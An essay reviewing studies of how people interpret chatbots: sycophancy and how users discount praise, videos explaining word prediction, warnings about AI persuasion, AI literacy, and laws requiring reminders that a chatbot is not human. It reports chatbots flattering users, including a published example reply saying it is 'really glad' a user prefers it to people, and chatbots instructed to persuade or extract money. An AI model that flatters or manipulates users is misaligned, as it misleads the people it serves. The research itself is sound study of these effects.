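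The researchers had instructed the model to change people's minds, which developers of ordinary chatbots don't do. Conlon and Schwardmann tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Before deciding, people talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither.

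The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those who had no conversation. The gap between them shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of its original size. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no conversation, so extra sycophancy removed the benefit but didn't make people more extreme.

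People may have allowed for the chatbot's flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that her business plan is good, and that a chatbot praises 95 percent of good plans and 80 percent of bad ones. Praise should raise her confidence only to 54 percent, while criticism should lower it to 20 percent. A user who knows that the chatbot flatters can therefore learn a lot from its rare objections. If she instead assumes that it praises 90 percent of good plans and only 30 percent of bad ones, the same praise will raise her confidence to 75 percent.

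People may learn to make this allowance by using chatbots. In the experiment, people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to a chatbot than less frequent users did. This is some of the best evidence that familiarity helps people with chatbots, although frequent users may differ in other ways, such as knowing how to ask better questions. Users also have to adjust the allowance when the model changes, because someone who learned how much the old model flattered could misjudge praise from its replacement.

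Users can also learn from a chatbot's noticeable errors, as they did from Mitsuku's, but spotting a wrong date does little to help them judge whether to believe its claims about its own feelings.

Developers can change those claims for everyone at once. Telegraph companies had no such way to correct customers who thought the wires were hollow. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 cut replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. The company was judging its own product by its own rules, but GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval* also suggest an improvement. A plainer manner need not drive users away, since people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to like the colder versions more over the weeks.

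The changes so far have not removed every misleading cue. OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot encourages him to value other people and explains that it is not there to replace them, but it also writes that it is "really glad" he enjoys talking with it.

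## Whether explanation corrects what use does not

When Joseph Weizenbaum introduced ELIZA in 1966, he wrote that once somebody explains a program's workings in plain enough language, "its magic crumbles away". His secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine and still wanted to use it in private. But she was one person, and researchers have since explained chatbots to hundreds of people in experiments and measured what changed.

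### Five minutes on word prediction

The most direct test comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues, in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. The machine video explained that language models generate text by predicting the next word. The tool video gave tips on using them. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how capable language models are of 40 things, from reasoning to getting hungry.

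| Video | All 40 capacities | Thinking and perceiving | Emotions and morals | Bodily feelings and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.89 | 4.58 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| Machines | 2.80 | 4.54 | 2.40 | 1.46 |
| Tools | 2.90 | 4.55 | 2.58 | 1.57 |
| Companions | 3.37 | 5.05 | 3.05 | 2.00 |

The machine video lowered the average by 0.09 points, which chance could easily produce. The experiment was large enough that a true reduction of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. The companion video raised the average by 0.48 points and also raised ratings of the 35 capacities it never mentioned.

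The machine video had little to correct, because people who saw no video already gave ratings near the bottom of the scale for bodily feelings. They gave high ratings mainly to capacities such as doing computations and remembering things, where a high rating is not clearly a mistake. An explanation might do more for people who think a chatbot loves them, but hardly any of these participants had used a companion app.

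Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 versus 4.47 on a seven-point scale). Someone could therefore learn how a language model works but keep a false belief about its feelings, and become more confident in that belief.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* also reports a follow-up from August 2025 with 604 new participants, in which the companion video again raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions using replies from Theta, a fictitious chatbot. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Some participants rated language models before this task and others after it. Among those who had watched the companion or tool video, people who had already used Theta rated thinking 0.4 to 0.5 points lower, but their ratings for emotions did not differ.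 The comparison was exploratory, and the difference in thinking ratings did not appear across all the groups together. Still, it fits the idea that people learn from failures they can see, since a self-contradiction is evidence of poor reasoning but not evidence about feelings.

The machine video did make people more careful. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched the video agreed with it in 57 percent of their answers, compared with 62 percent for all participants. The video could not show them which facts were right, and participants overall agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80 percent) than when it was right (71 percent). A typical session took less than twenty minutes, so neither experiment shows whether these effects lasted until the next day.

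Both experiments also recorded only what people told a researcher. Peters notes that people can attribute consciousness privately, or indirectly through remarks such as "it cares". Someone who watched the machine video could give consciousness the lowest rating and later write to a chatbot as if it cared.

### Knowledge and behavior

Chen and colleagues describe two reasons why people credit things with minds they lack. The observer may know too little, as when small children think their toys have feelings. Or the thing's behavior may prompt the attribution regardless of what the observer knows. Adults who know that the shapes on a screen are only shapes still describe them as having goals when they move in certain ways. An explanation can supply missing knowledge, but it doesn't change the behavior that prompts the attribution.

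Warmth seems to be the chatbot behavior that matters most. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analyzed more than 2,000 conversations. The chatbot's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted how humanlike people found it. Its competence predicted how much they trusted it and how useful they found it, but not how humanlike it seemed. Someone who watches a video about word prediction then returns to a chatbot that is just as warm as before. To compare the effects of explanation and warmth, researchers could give the explanation to half the users of a warm chatbot and half the users of a cold one, and follow all of them for several weeks.

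### What a mechanical description can settle

Popular explanations often conclude that because a language model only predicts the next word, it does not understand or want anything. Shevlin, in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that this does not follow, because almost any system that processes information has several correct descriptions at once. He takes the idea from the vision scientist David Marr and illustrates it with the human sense of temperature. One description gives its purpose, detecting whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. A second gives the procedure, comparing signals from warmth and cold sensors. A third names the nerve cells that carry the signals. None of them mentions feeling warm, yet people do feel warm. If a complete mechanical description were enough to rule out mental terms, it would rule them out for humans too.

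The mechanism still matters for some mental terms. People with aphantasia report no mental images, but they can solve puzzles that others solve by picturing a rotating object. They count as solving these puzzles without images, rather than with an unusual kind of image, because the term "mental image" refers partly to how a mind does the job. Shevlin thinks "pain" and "nausea" are similar terms. Learning that a chatbot has no body is therefore a good reason to doubt that it ever feels sick, but learning that it predicts words is not enough to show that it has nothing like a belief.

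Explaining where a chatbot's statements come from gives people more reason to doubt what it says about itself than explaining that it predicts words. A system can both predict words and have beliefs. But a chatbot could say "I'm happy" because it is happy or because it was trained on human writing, and the training is enough to explain the sentence.

Bayes' rule shows how far such an explanation should change a belief. In the invented example, the chatbot user judged a kind reply by the standards of friendship, and that one reply raised his belief in the chatbot's sympathy from 10 percent to 50 percent. Once he learns that training produces kind replies with or without sympathy, he should treat the reply as almost no evidence and return to about 10 percent. The explanation gives him little reason to go much lower.

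Explanation can correct misconceptions about how a chatbot works, such as the idea that it looks up its answers in a database, and can change how much weight people give to a chatbot's kind words. Explanation cannot settle whether the chatbot has any experience. An experiment that counts every drop in how much of a mind people attribute to a chatbot as a success therefore measures scepticism rather than accuracy.

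### Warnings about persuasion

People seem to benefit more from learning what someone may have instructed a chatbot to do. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued with each person about a political question, usually against their own view. Without the warning, people's attitudes moved about 8 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this shift by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant further difference, and the warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI.

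Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes immediately after the conversation, so the protection may not last. The warning was accurate for everyone who saw it, because the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade. Outside an experiment, the same warning might make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a conspiracy theory, which is what GPT-4 Turbo was doing in the 2024 experiments. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to later studies.

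Simply labelling a message as AI-written does less. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which such labels did not reliably reduce a message's influence. This makes sense, since the label doesn't change the argument the reader has to judge. But learning that somebody told the machine to persuade gives the reader a reason to look for what it left out.

Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson on 274 Americans. About half of them played the part of a language model in training. They guessed the next word, imitated sample answers and tried to pick the replies that a scoring system would rate highest, and they saw their error score rise when they chose badly. The others watched a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked participants in both groups for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or steered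 them toward a particular hotel.

The role-players had 42 percent lower odds of being persuaded, so if half of the other group gave in, about 37 percent of the role-players would have. The true reduction in odds could be anywhere from about 1 to 66 percent. Refusing the chatbot was not always the better choice, since one of the three requests was for a real charity. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, so learning how a model is trained lowered trust no more than a history lesson did.

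### People who know less about AI

Explaining AI could also affect how much people want to use it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI and compared it with their willingness to use it. Across seven studies, one comparing 27 countries and the others surveying between 234 and 1,099 people each, those who knew less were generally more willing. Most people they polled expected the opposite.

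The difference was modest. Among 234 American undergraduates, each extra right answer on a 25-question test went with a drop of 0.05 points, on a five-point scale, in willingness to have a chatbot write their assignments, or half a point for ten more right answers. People with low scores were more likely to say that AI seems magical and fills them with awe. They also thought it less capable and feared it more, so they were not simply more optimistic. Knowledgeable people, however, were more willing to hand over tasks that do not seem to need human qualities.

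The evidence is weaker for chatbots. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the study in which 401 people reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool. Knowledge was clearly related to whether people had tried image generators, health apps and other tools that do not mainly produce text. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the relationship was small, and its statistical significance depended on which other characteristics the analysis took into account.

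Tully and colleagues measured knowledge without changing it, so their work doesn't show whether teaching people about AI would put them off it. Chen's experiment suggests it might not, because people who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7). Tully and colleagues nevertheless tell companies that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal and that marketing to people who know less may benefit them. A company that followed this advice would have a reason not to correct misconceptions, as websites had with the label "privacy policy".

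### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require a much simpler explanation. WUWM (2026) reports that New York and California are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real. New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's requires one wherever a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, with regular reminders for users the company knows to be minors. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Such notices can correct the belief, held by 6 percent of Searchlight respondents, that a person writes the replies, but they do not address the more common belief that the chatbot understands or cares.

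Reminders that a chatbot is not human may hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University. They argue that people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation will gain little from a reminder, and that it could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. The harm probably depends on the subject, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. A reminder could hurt someone confiding that they are lonely and do less harm in a calmer conversation.

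This conclusion rests on argument rather than a trial. Michigan State University (2026) notes that the two researchers call for studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how they should be worded. A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to see reminders or not, then track their distress and beliefs for some months. Shevlin gives a reason to expect small effects on belief. A user of a product such as Replika can stay detached only by constantly suppressing reactions that the product is designed to provoke, and a notice every three hours interrupts those reactions only briefly.

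### Teaching people or changing the product

Turow and colleagues faced the same choice with privacy policies and called for both media literacy programmes and limits on who could use the label. In 2012 Se-Hoon Jeong, Hyunyi Cho and Yoori Hwang combined 51 evaluations of such programmes and found an average improvement of 0.37 standard deviations. Programmes with more sessions had larger gains.

Lessons about AI are newer, and researchers have followed their effects only briefly. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a school workshop improved how students managed a language model during a science task. The test took place two days after the workshop, a longer gap than in the video, warning or role-play experiments. All the students came from one school, and attendance depended on their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

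A programme also has to reach every new user, and parts of it go out of date as products change. Changing the product reaches people who would never attend a lesson. In a rough comparison, with all ratings converted to a 100-point scale, the machine video lowered attributed capacities by about 1.5 points and the companion video raised them by 8. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one made a 4.9-point difference to belief that AI is conscious. The questions differed, but what a company says about its chatbot and how the chatbot talks seem to matter more than a short lesson on how it works.

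Shevlin suggests that companies design chatbots not to claim states they plausibly lack, such as emotions and bodily sensations, while letting them speak of what they believe or intend. This would remove some of the false evidence and keep the friendly tone. But it would protect people only while they used that product, and a user who moved to a companion app would meet the same claims. By contrast, knowing that somebody may have instructed a chatbot to persuade is useful with any chatbot.

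Orchinik and Rand's warning takes seconds to read, so a product could show it when it is needed. But an organisation that has told its chatbot to persuade people has the least reason to show such a warning. A browser or phone maker could show it instead, or a law could require it.
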